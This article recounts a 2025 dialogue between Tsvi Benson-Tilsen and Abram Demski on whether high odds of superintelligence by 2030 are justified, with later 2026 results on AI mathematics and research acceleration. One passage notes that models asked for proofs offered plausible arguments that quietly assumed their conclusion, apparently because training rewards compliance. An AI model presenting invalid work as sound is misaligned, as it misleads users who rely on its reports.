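# "Do confident short timelines make sense?": the 2025 dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski

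## What did the two disagree about, and how sure was each?

In debates about AI risk, a person's "timelines" are their beliefs about when AI will reach a given level, usually one where it could outdo people at nearly everything and endanger them. Short timelines put that date within about ten years, and often by 2030. In 2025 the main evidence for them was the progress of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of human writing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (15 July 2025), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argued over how much confidence in short timelines that progress can support.

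Both men had done research in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed minds. They disagree about when the kind of AI they discuss will arrive, but they agree that it could kill everyone, and the dialogue closes with a call to stop all research towards it.

They had discussed timelines on and off for some time before recording a video call with a few other people. Benson-Tilsen botched the recording and lost the beginning and the last third. He was unsatisfied with the call and still couldn't see how Demski and others had become so sure, so the two continued in writing. The written exchange is messy. Each man answers quoted fragments of the other's last message, sometimes before reading all of it and once after a gap of weeks. By the end both were complaining about the threading, and many points never got a reply.

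Benson-Tilsen took part because he thinks people who work on AI risk put too much into plans that only help if the dangerous AI arrives within ten years. Demski took part because he had noticed that his timelines depended on whom he had last talked to. His median date for superintelligence was decades away after a conversation with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after one with Samuel Buteau or Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. When Benson-Tilsen told him to "argue or update", he took it as a chance to find out whether his current view would hold up. His admission matters for reading his numbers, because the evidence does not tightly constrain an estimate that moves by decades depending on whom he last talked to.

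### AGI, ASI and "LP25"

The two could not agree on what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means. Benson-Tilsen had given his definition in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). AGI in his sense has very large effects on the world in the same way humanity does, by working out how to work things out, using that to learn a great deal, and building powerful artefacts with what it learns. How it has those effects matters as much as the effects themselves. He wrote that a narrow program that searched through arrangements of atoms and found a way to do atomically precise manufacturing could threaten everyone's life and still would not be AGI.

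Demski used "AGI" for the fairly general systems that already existed in 2025, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for the dangerous kind that can do almost anything better than people. Half of their argument was about whether current systems are generally intelligent at all, and Demski's usage assumed that they are. Benson-Tilsen called this usage "very very stupid" and proposed "LP25", for "learning programs in 2025", as a neutral label.

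Demski used the term as he did because the "general" in AGI was introduced as a contrast with narrow AI, such as chess engines, programs that look for one thing in X-rays, and software that matches taxis to riders. He thought that if every AI system ever built were lined up from narrow to general, a very large gap would separate LLMs from all the rest. He accepted LP25 anyway and kept ASI for what comes later. One commenter expected "ASI" to lose its meaning too, because people would announce that superintelligence had arrived once a chatbot was superhuman at something like protein engineering, and everyone else would then need a new term.

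The two definitions cover roughly the same future systems, but Demski defines ASI by what a system can do, while Benson-Tilsen defines AGI by how a system gains its abilities. A system that beat every expert by recombining what people already know might count as ASI but not as AGI. When Demski interpreted Benson-Tilsen's argument in terms of ASI, he remarked that the translation was not totally safe.

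### The odds

The figures, in the order in which they appeared (those for 2023 come from Benson-Tilsen's essay):

| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI within 10 to 15 years | 3% to 10% |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI in the 45 or so years after that | 40% to 45% (median date near 2075) |
| Demski | start of the dialogue, in Benson-Tilsen's words | fast, unbounded, self-improving general intelligence by 2029 | about 50% |
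| Demski | middle of the dialogue, in Benson-Tilsen's words | AGI by 2030 | 60% |
| Benson-Tilsen | middle of the dialogue | the AI companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030 | above 0.1%, under 4% |
| Demski | near the end of the dialogue | an intelligence explosion before 2030 | about 30% |
| Benson-Tilsen | comments | no period given | "around 1% or .5%" |

Demski's first two figures may not reflect a change of mind, since an extra year can easily account for a ten-point difference, but the drop to 30% does. It came after he read Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay and then thought through, step by step, what would have to happen over the next few years for an intelligence explosion to start before 2030. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The exercise left him unsure that one starting so soon was plausible.

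Demski gives the 30% figure again in his closing remarks, but for a slightly different claim. He imagines that by 2027 AI can search and combine every existing human idea about intelligence and easily turn ideas into working code. From there, he puts 30% on people building strongly superhuman AI within a few more years. He does not say whether the figure is conditional on that scenario. If it is, his overall odds should be somewhat lower than 30%, unless he was nearly certain the scenario would happen.

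Benson-Tilsen's last figure is also ambiguous, since it could be a yearly probability or a total up to the end of 2030. In the comments, Demski recalled that in an unrecorded conversation Benson-Tilsen had counted anything above 1% by the end of 2030 as "high confidence". Benson-Tilsen protested that he had repeatedly given his own probabilities as around 1% or .5%, and he pointed to the 2023 essay. Demski took this as a total up to the end of 2030, the period they had just been discussing, and Benson-Tilsen did not correct him. But the essay contains no such total. It has 3% to 10% over 10 to 15 years, or between 0.2% and 1% a year, so a yearly figure would fit his reference better. The remark means 0.5% to 1% by the end of 2030 if the figure is a total, and roughly 3% to 5% if it is yearly. Both are far below Demski's figure, and Benson-Tilsen thought even a 0.1% risk was an atrocity that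 should make everyone stop at once.

Cole Wyeth, a commenter who also doubted short timelines, reserved "high confidence" for probabilities of 75% and above. Demski pointed out that none of his figures had ever been that high, and asked whether Wyeth was arguing against him at all. Wyeth was, since he thought 60% by 2030 was too high. Demski argued that confidence only means something relative to a baseline, so 1% is a bold claim to a person who thinks 0.001% is right. A better term, "high credence", comes from a later reply in the thread, along with the example of someone who somehow knew that their lottery ticket was one of three possible winners. That person would not be confident of winning, but would know something remarkable.

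Benson-Tilsen thought Demski's odds needed explaining, but he drew no sharp line for when odds do. If someone gave 10% by 2030, he would disagree but struggle to find anything to discuss from the number alone, and in the dialogue he says that 15% would not have struck him as so unusual. At about 25%, he would expect two people to be able to locate their disagreement by comparing reasons, and he would start to think the other person's odds were leading them into bad plans. On reflection, he thought even 10% might lead to bad plans if it implied something like 20% by 2035. By these standards, Demski's odds still needed explaining at the end of the dialogue, though they had moved much closer to Benson-Tilsen's.

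### The unstated premise

Benson-Tilsen's main complaint is that people with short timelines don't explain their reasoning. He often asks them to, mostly without success, so he wrote out the argument for them. In his version, they argue that AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks. They accept that these systems may still do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks, but they expect current research programmes to produce systems that succeed at those too very soon, because the list of successes keeps growing.

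As it stands the conclusion does not follow. A growing list of tasks of one kind is not yet a reason to expect success at another kind. Benson-Tilsen calls the argument an enthymeme, meaning an argument that leaves a premise unstated, and he offers candidates for the missing piece:

- The tasks that AI systems succeed at have been getting more novel and creative, and the trend will continue.
- Current systems are not very creative, but they don't need to be, because they can help human researchers reach creative AI within a couple of years.
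- Current systems are already fully creative, so the concession about novel tasks was a mistake.

It could also be a mixture, or something he had not thought of. The first candidate annoyed him further because it is also an induction, and he wanted to know what justifies it.

Demski thought current models were a little creative and likely to improve, and that an intelligence explosion did not centrally depend on their creativity anyway. Benson-Tilsen understood each point but did not see how together they justified a 60% chance in five years. He kept asking what Demski thought he saw.

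Demski disliked the question. Suppose Alice and Bob are squinting at something far away, and Alice sees a truck but Bob says it is a grain silo. Asking Bob what he thinks he sees doesn't help Alice, because he has just told her. She would do better to ask where the top of the silo is, or to point out the wheels. Demski suggested that they look instead for cruxes, claims where changing one's mind would also change the larger conclusion. He said he was setting out a view as well as he could, and that he neither expected it to convince anyone nor thought it should.

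This is a fair description of how people hold forecasts, but it concedes a lot. If the reasons for 60% should not persuade a careful listener, it is hard to see why they should have moved Demski so far. He made a further concession at the end. He had been inclined to argue that even if current models had no creativity, a wave of AI-assisted innovation in AI would soon supply it. He realized that, on some meanings of "creative", this wave will not come unless the models already have a little creativity. In that case, the second candidate premise depends on the first, which Benson-Tilsen had asked him to justify. In his closing remarks, Benson-Tilsen said he still could not have stated Demski's case, even for 30%, in a form Demski would accept.

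### Five steps and a bridge

Benson-Tilsen did spell out his own argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A given piece of silicon does not implement those ideas by default, just as piles of steel don't happen to be bridges.
3. So, before one looks at particular evidence, general intelligence is probably a long way off.
4. No strong body of evidence shows that people already have all or most of the ideas.
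5. One should therefore be fairly uninformed about the date, with some lean towards sooner, and an uninformed stance spreads the probability over a long period.

Demski accepted the first step and correctly expected that they differed over how hard the ideas are. Benson-Tilsen had in mind the sort of idea that most people never have and an epochal genius has several times, after long struggle. Demski asked why that should be the right comparison. In his experience, a person can sit down with a typical algorithm and make it ten or a hundred times faster by finding a few improvements. He added that AI researchers get quick feedback, since they can try something and see if it works.

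He accepted the second step too, adding that bridges become a lot more likely where people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen had met this reply before. In his 2023 essay, he had already used the bridge to argue against what he calls the "no blockers" intuition, the feeling that the old obstacles have gone and so AGI could come at any time. He argued that a bridge does not stay up merely because nobody can name a reason for it to fall. Kokotajlo had objected that some things do work that way, since animal breeders get results with almost no understanding of what goes on inside the animal. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders select from a stock of genes that evolution has already optimised, and AI researchers have no such stock of minds. He agreed that the many people working on AGI may well find whatever is missing, but he thought people were treating this forecast of future understanding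 as understanding they already had.

Demski said that the third step does not follow from the first two, and that a similar argument would seem to show that bridges are a long way off. A third person replied in the comments that there was nothing wrong with that conclusion, because at most times when there were no bridges, bridges *were* a long way off. The mistake, on this view, would be to keep arguing from the prior after seeing evidence that many of the ideas were already known.

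Demski replied that it depends on what one counts as prior. Once there were people, simple bridges were likely to follow soon, because people find them useful and easy to make. Pointing out that steel doesn't assemble itself suggests a prior based only on physics, under which even a planet with intelligent life would be unexpected. Under that prior, almost everything in the modern world looks wildly improbable, and one would have to take into account the existence of people, the industrial revolution and several decades of computing before using it to judge anything about AI. He worried that the line between "prior" and "evidence" could keep shifting until his kind of reasoning counted as neither.

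Benson-Tilsen said he did not stand by the physics of the analogy. He restated his point as one about a person, with understanding and purposes, who cannot put beams together into a bridge without knowing something about loads and steel. Demski thought this was better, but noted that people who have already gathered the beams can usually build the bridge. He said the useful part of the analogy is the case where nobody has invented trigonometry. His own picture of early superintelligence was an architect who throws so many beams into the water that the heap sticks out and one can technically drive across it. He guessed that Benson-Tilsen saw the situation as more like building a bridge without even an intuitive grasp of gravity. Benson-Tilsen said that, if he had to guess, it was more like that, and that the heap would collapse under the first truck.

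Demski has the stronger argument on the narrow point, but it helps his case less than it might seem. The third step has little force of its own once one allows for how many people are trying to build AGI. That leaves the fourth step, which concerns how adequate the existing ideas are. Demski himself called this the important question. He answered briefly that he can talk to his computer as he would to a person. He supposed that both of them would count this as strong evidence if Benson-Tilsen did not claim that such talk has turned out to need less general intelligence than people had thought. Benson-Tilsen replied that one can talk to it like a person in some respects and not in others.

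To the fifth step Demski gave no separate answer, and it deserves one, because being uninformed does not by itself yield odds as low as Benson-Tilsen's. In 2023 he put 40% to 45% on a stretch of about 45 years, or roughly one percentage point a year. Spread evenly, that rate would give the next five years about 5%. The same essay hints at what pushes the figure lower. A proper model, he wrote there, might start from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for a fixed number of events that arrive one after another at a constant average rate, which suits a view on which several insights are missing and each has to wait for the last. With k ideas missing and an average of m years for each, the chance that all of them arrive within t years is

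1 − e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where x = t/m.

Neither man calculated how the number of missing ideas affects the odds. If the average total wait is 45 years, the chance of having every missing idea within the first five is about 10% if one is missing, 2% if two are, and 0.5% if three are. Demski's 60% is about what one gets for a single missing idea with an average wait of five years. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how many ideas the "several" in the first step means and how long each takes, the two questions on which they had the least evidence. Benson-Tilsen's last request was for something that would narrow this down. To forecast a first bridge within a few years, he wrote, one would want to have seen a proof of concept for its core elements, and he could not tell whether Demski thought the language models of 2025 were such a proof of concept.

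## Can language models go beyond what people have already written?

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that people have drawn only one of two conclusions from the impressive behaviour of language models. They concluded, rightly in his view, that the models are surprisingly general. He thinks they should also have concluded that such behaviour takes less general intelligence than people had thought. This is his reply to the view that language models are strong evidence that people already have most of the ideas that general intelligence needs.

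Benson-Tilsen's example is category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. If a person says certain sentences about category theory, a listener can infer that the speaker almost certainly has an "intuitive physics" of the objects, and can recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, or add a property to an object and have some sense of what follows. Benson-Tilsen says this inference fails for language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by existing data. Many of the best signs of understanding take a long time to show, are hard to score and provide few examples to train on.

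Demski had run into the same problem. He could use a model as an interactive textbook on category theory and find no flaw in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes as soon as his question differed slightly from the textbook's. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got a plausible argument that at some point assumed what it was meant to prove. Newer versions made the same errors in ways that were harder to spot. He suspected that training was the main cause. Developers reward models for doing what the user asks, so a model asked for a proof will offer one whether or not it is valid.

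Demski also accepted part of the "missing update", because he had expected models this fluent to understand much more. In the scenario behind his short timelines, though, he was wrong only about the timing. The models of 2025 would be like the first aeroplanes, with the rest of the understanding arriving later.

### Ideas that a mind reaches for itself

Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" when a mind arrives at it for itself instead of copying it, even if other people had the idea first. For example, a child forms the concept of a chair largely on their own and only then learns the word. He thinks language models don't learn this way, and that the question of whether AGI is near is about the ability to do so. A commenter suggested that the intelligence needed to add to human knowledge is rare even among people. Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He thinks nearly every child has it and uses it to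 build a whole conceptual world, but that this doesn't add to human knowledge because earlier people have already found the easy ideas.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that a model could pick up this ability from text, because people write down so little of how they think. Mathematicians publish cleaned-up results and usually leave out the failed ideas and false starts. Few have described the process of discovery, as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard did.

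Demski agreed that a model can't reconstruct a mind from its writings, but he didn't think it had to. His argument required only that models in the near future could represent the important habits of thought and that their training data would favour those habits. He said this was probably a crux for both men. As an example of how it might happen, he described a model that gets better at proving theorems mostly by improving the tactics in its written reasoning, until it can improve further only by inventing new abstractions for the problem in front of it.

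### How high is the ceiling?

Demski had started with a simpler argument. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, and Claude 3 Opus roughly like a graduate student in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence at all, because the models learn from what people write. Demski conceded that this sank the argument as he had put it. He then described how each new training method had raised the limit:

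1. Imitation. A model that only learns to continue human text can at best do what people can produce a lot of examples of.
2. Human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first to score well. The limit rises to what people can recognise as good. In practice it is lower, since the second model learns imperfectly and the raters are often in a hurry.
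3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model reasons at length about problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Now the limit is whatever people can test, and they can test performance far above their own.

Benson-Tilsen asked whether Demski's disappointing conversations about category theory were a test in this sense. Demski said they were, because someone could make a benchmark out of them. Benson-Tilsen thought benchmarks were poor indicators of general intelligence because their tasks tend to be short, clearly scored and similar to one another. Evolution, by comparison, selected for whatever was useful over an entire life.

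During the recorded call, one participant suggested that language models could reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Demski thought that, even without any of the creativity Benson-Tilsen had in mind, a system near this limit would beat every human expert at questions of expertise and might be quite dangerous. He then proposed a higher limit, the "inductive closure". To reach it, a system would also guess general rules from known cases, deduce what follows from them, guess again from the results, and so on.

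A commenter pointed out that the deductive closure is far too powerful. The closure of the axioms of set theory alone contains every theorem provable from them, including the answer to every open problem they can settle. A program that tries all possible proofs in turn is easy to write and would eventually find each theorem, but it is useless. Demski agreed that he should have limited the computation.

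This correction matters more than either of them noticed, because what a reasoner can reach with limited computation depends on its concepts. A good definition can make a hopelessly long proof short. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) says his second-best theorem is "shockingly easy to prove" and takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. A system that could not form such concepts would have to rely on brute computation instead, and would often fail. So Demski cannot set creativity aside and still assume that the ceiling is high.

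### The two experiments

Demski's best evidence that models have a little creativity was *Connecting the Dots* (2024), an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They further trained existing language models on scattered facts that pointed only indirectly to something hidden. In one test, the training data gave distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name, and the model could afterwards identify the city as Paris. In the test Demski cites, the training data gave only inputs and outputs of an unspecified function, and the model could then sometimes write the Python code for that function. The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complex hidden structures.

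Demski took this to show that models can learn new concepts by induction. Benson-Tilsen thought it showed a model attaching a new name to something it already had, and he considered the naming the unimportant part in the case of the chair. He suggested that Demski had skimmed the abstract and believed it too readily. Demski had talked to the author instead of reading the paper, and he came to suspect that he and Benson-Tilsen disagreed more about the word "creative" than about the experiment.

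Benson-Tilsen's reading is better. The model already knew about Paris before the experiment and only had to work out which city the code name referred to. A short Python function is likewise built from familiar operations. The result supports the inductive closure, since the model inferred a fact that no single training example contained, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can form a concept when it lacks the component ideas.

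The other experiment is the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. A child hears somewhere under 100 million words by the early teens. According to Demski, the entrants reached about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, by changing the architecture somewhat and going over the same text more times. GPT-2 was trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text, perhaps seven billion words, so if his comparison is right, the entrants needed roughly 70 times less text.

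This result had changed Demski's mind. He used to think that transformers, the kind of network behind almost all language models, could not represent human concepts properly and had to memorise many cases where a person would use one generalisation. If that were right, nobody should have been able to train a model to GPT-2's command of language on so little text. He thought the entrants got no further because their budgets were small, and that a bigger effort might reach GPT-4's level or beyond with the amount of data a human learns from.

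Benson-Tilsen replied, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" When a commenter later made a similar case to Demski's, Benson-Tilsen asked whether they were updating on hypothetical evidence. The BabyLM result does count against Demski's old view, but it provides little evidence about the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is the one in dispute. Much of the difference between those two models is knowledge of the world, and 100 million words can't contain most of what GPT-4 knows, however efficiently a model learns from them.

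### Three predictions

Demski worried about what he called "god of the gaps" arguments. He thought it was too easy to keep redefining "creative" as whatever AI can't do yet, particularly since many innovations look obvious afterwards. Even a calculator literally goes beyond human knowledge when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, so people have to decide what counts, and they can always set the standard just above AI's latest success. Demski asked Benson-Tilsen for concrete predictions.

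Benson-Tilsen found this annoying, because people can use a demand for predictions to avoid thinking about an idea that is still unclear. But he had already made some, and he copied them into the dialogue. He thought that in the next few years language models probably would not:

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians;
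- do insightful science on their own;
- perform as well as current models after training on 300 times less data.

He later thought the last figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000. He meant that a model trained on ten times as much text as a smart, well-read person reads in books by the age of 40 would not match the leading models. BabyLM does not come close to testing this. If a leading model trains on, say, 15 trillion words, a 300-fold cut still leaves 50 billion, which is 500 times the larger BabyLM limit, and the entrants were aiming at a far weaker model. Benson-Tilsen also called data efficiency a side issue. He said a model of GPT-4's quality trained on that little text would confuse him and shorten his timelines somewhat, but models that created interesting concepts would shorten them much more.

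A commenter was surprised that nobody had mentioned AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests decide which versions survive. Among other things, it had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of its improvements came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness". The commenter didn't think so, and Benson-Tilsen said he learned little about AGI from it. By contrast, he would count producing mathematical concepts in an originary way as a fairly strong sign of general intelligence. Demski was also unsurprised by AlphaEvolve and did not think it settled any of their disagreements.

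In early 2026, another reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether he had changed his mind now that language models were solving open problems, including two posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He answered that he had changed it very little, though he had not evaluated the results. He considered proving something nontrivial for the first time a weaker sign than thinking of a concept that mathematicians then find interesting, because it is a much broader category. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began to take many concepts from the models' reasoning and use them in further theory, but added that even this might be possible without being much of a step towards general intelligence.

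The hedge is the kind of move Demski was worried about, because it weakens in advance the main test Benson-Tilsen had offered. That worry doesn't apply to his distinction between proofs and concepts, which he had drawn by 2025, before the results it now has to account for.

### The proofs of 2026

Those results go far beyond AlphaEvolve's. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the maximum grows no faster than n^(1 + C/log log n), for some constant C, and the model found arrangements that exceed this bound. It used tools from algebraic number theory, which few would expect in an elementary question about distances. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers, a Fields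 medallist, noted that the model had relied on highly non-trivial human mathematics, but he did not think that any human should get credit for the solution.

In August, a staff member at Anthropic who is not a mathematician told a research version of the company's model Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. It says that all the zeros that matter for the distribution of the prime numbers lie on one line. Claude didn't prove it, but did prove that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On the second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while the staff member contributed little more than "keep going" and "believe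 in yourself". The proof combines recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

This is close to what Demski meant by the deductive closure, if we add the limit on computation. The main ingredients were in print, but nobody had combined them. If mathematics counts as science, Benson-Tilsen's second prediction also failed within about a year of the dialogue. A person chose the problem, but Claude chose the approach and found a result that experts in the field had missed. Demski's complaint that models could not prove new theorems without cheating is also out of date.

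The first prediction has held up better. The most serious challenge to it is a result about the six-dimensional sphere. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a "complex structure", roughly a consistent way to label the points of each small patch with complex numbers. By 1951 mathematicians had settled every case except dimension six. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a complex structure there, although an influential 1996 paper had claimed that none could exist. In *Transformation*, a weekly column for *Quanta Magazine*, Kakaes quotes the mathematician Philip Engel, who expects a "little bit of a zoo" as others generalise the construction. If that happens, mathematicians will be building on something an AI found. Still, Hopf had already said what to look for, so Claude did not have to come up with the concept.

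On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean had confirmed the proof by the next day.

Claude proved it with guidance from Alpöge, who had combined two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work towards the matching situation in the real one. Claude then outpaced him, and parts of the argument lie outside his expertise. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

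Nobody can say yet whether the proof contains concepts that other mathematicians will want. Experts told *Quanta* that Alpöge's outline made no sense to them, and his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) collects some early reactions in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof does not answer. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

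Kasra Rafi and Bruce Schneier had made the sceptical case in August, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*. They accept that AI systems are creative in that they recombine existing ideas in novel ways, but they had not seen one develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, offers a compatible explanation in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He thinks AI does so well in mathematics largely because people spent centuries building the field's definitions and theories. Benson-Tilsen could say the same, and it would give him a reason to expect less from AI in fields that still lack definitions, as he thinks the study of intelligence does.

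Rafi and Schneier wrote before the Riemann proof, and before OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow in September. Mathematicians have not yet adopted a new framework from either result, but it is early. On 6 October alone, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, complain that the release overwhelms human mathematicians, who have to read, criticise and generalise a result before it becomes shared knowledge. If they are right, a useful new concept could go unnoticed in one of those manuscripts for years. The lack of widely adopted AI concepts by December 2026 therefore only weakly supports Benson-Tilsen, because his test depends on how fast people read as well as on what the models can do.

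## What could justify high odds of superintelligence by 2030?

Demski's forecast depends on language models speeding up AI research until people and AI systems together find whatever the models lack. The models don't have to invent concepts as well as mathematicians do for this to happen. *AI 2027* had persuaded him that models can lag behind people in many ways and still be on course for superintelligence, provided they keep improving at the few skills AI research depends on, mainly programming and long independent work, because the other skills can catch up later.

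Benson-Tilsen declined to read what he called "a long fiction piece". He guessed he would start to disagree with it at the point where AI has ideas novel enough to lead to AGI. So Demski gave his own account of how the next few years might go.

### Two routes

Demski started from a conservative baseline, in which companies only enlarge their current systems and make minor changes. He expected steady gains in "conceptual resolution", roughly how much detail a model can keep consistent at once. The image generators of 2025 could draw one or two people well but still botched hands and limbs in a crowd. Tools such as calculators would make up for some of these limits. Models would also handle more text at once, which should help with long tasks. When Claude played the video game Pokémon, it often went round in circles, partly because it had to keep summarising its record of the game to free up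 space.

For progress like this to start an intelligence explosion before 2030, Demski thought one of two things had to happen:

1. One or two major changes in training method lead from the models of 2025 to AI research assistants capable of major innovation.
2. Scaling alone gets there before the money for it runs out, around 2028.

Demski had seen two changes of the size he meant: the chat training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024. At that rate, one every two years, human researchers would make only one or two more before AI assistants began to multiply their productivity.

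For the second route, Demski relied on an analysis by Vladimir Nesov, in which the computing power of a leading training system grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55 times a year. At that rate, it would grow 568-fold by July 2030. If nothing else about AI changed, Demski would put the probability of superintelligence by 2030 at no more than 10%. He gave scaling some weight because larger models learn more from the same data. He compared the models of 2025 to a parrot trained on the whole internet, which might do well on textbook examples and struggle with anything else simply because its brain is small.

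At least 20 points of his 30% must therefore come from changes in method that nobody had made when he wrote. Two such changes in a few years are a good reason to expect more, but they don't show how many are needed to reach superintelligence.

### Whack-a-mole

Mateusz Bagiński, who took part in the recorded call, objected by comparing the discussion to debates about AI safety. In those debates, a pessimist names a danger, an optimist suggests a fix, and after several rounds the pessimist says that a danger nobody has thought of will kill everyone anyway. Bagiński thought Demski was now in the optimist's position. Demski could suggest a remedy for each flaw in language models that Benson-Tilsen named, but he should expect more flaws that nobody had described yet. To forecast that superintelligence would arrive soon, Bagiński argued, Demski would need a systematic understanding of intelligence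 that dealt with all these flaws in advance.

Demski replied that failure does much less harm in capability research. A researcher who fails to make a model smarter can try again, whereas the first safety problem that people miss in a superintelligent AI can kill them. People also only have to make AI good enough to take over fixing the remaining flaws.

Bagiński answered in the comments that retries don't help if a "latent generator" causes the flaws and keeps producing new ones. He thought researchers might overcome the generator with unlimited time, but the claim in dispute was a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030. Demski thought they might well succeed anyway, because each improvement in AI gives them better tools and the pattern of flaws might lead them to the cause. Bagiński thought this was rather unlikely and preferred that nobody test it.

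He is right that a deadline limits the number of retries, but he gave little reason to think the flaws share a cause. Others in the thread suggested possible causes. Cole Wyeth suggested that models lack "continual learning", since their weights stay fixed after training, and that they can't reason deeply enough inside the network. Another commenter added the lack of long-term memory and thought the two gaps explained nearly everything. If so, the remaining work would look quite manageable. Benson-Tilsen rejected both proposals as cases of "we just need X", where a person names a missing part and assumes without argument that nothing else is missing.

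### AI that carries out other people's ideas

Demski thought that a major bottleneck in AI for more than 50 years had been the failure to combine the insights of separate papers in one system. He expected AI that removed this bottleneck to cause an explosion of capabilities, even if it had no originality and people still chose what to try. His example was cognitive architecture, the attempt to design a whole mind out of interacting parts. A professor in that field might have a vision that takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to implement. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea, and learning so quickly what works would help them develop new ones.

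Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam, first under an inch deep and now several feet. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was alarming, but thought the water came from another dam upstream that was already fully open. He meant that models had improved because developers distilled a huge stock of human writing, which they can't do twice. Demski replied that the flood would burst a second dam, the automation of research. Benson-Tilsen offered his own analogy, in which people see carriages with one horse, then two, four and eight, and conclude that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. People later built far more powerful vehicles, but only after several other inventions.

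Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but he doubted that it would more than double the pace. He thought that ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many of the rare ideas he had in mind. He also thought that the AI companies weren't working on those ideas. Companies test changes in small training runs before paying for a big one, so they mostly learn about problems that show up in small runs. He thought that working three times faster on the wrong thing would make little difference.

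Some measurements of the speed-up now exist. In November 2026 OpenAI published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
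| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain part of the gain. Results vary a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Demski's bottleneck seems to be easing. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the average one ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. The evidence on ideas is more mixed. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had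 "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has produced the closest thing to a test of Benson-Tilsen's factor of two. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. If changes in training method became more frequent by the same factor, there would be about four in the four years to the end of 2030 instead of two.

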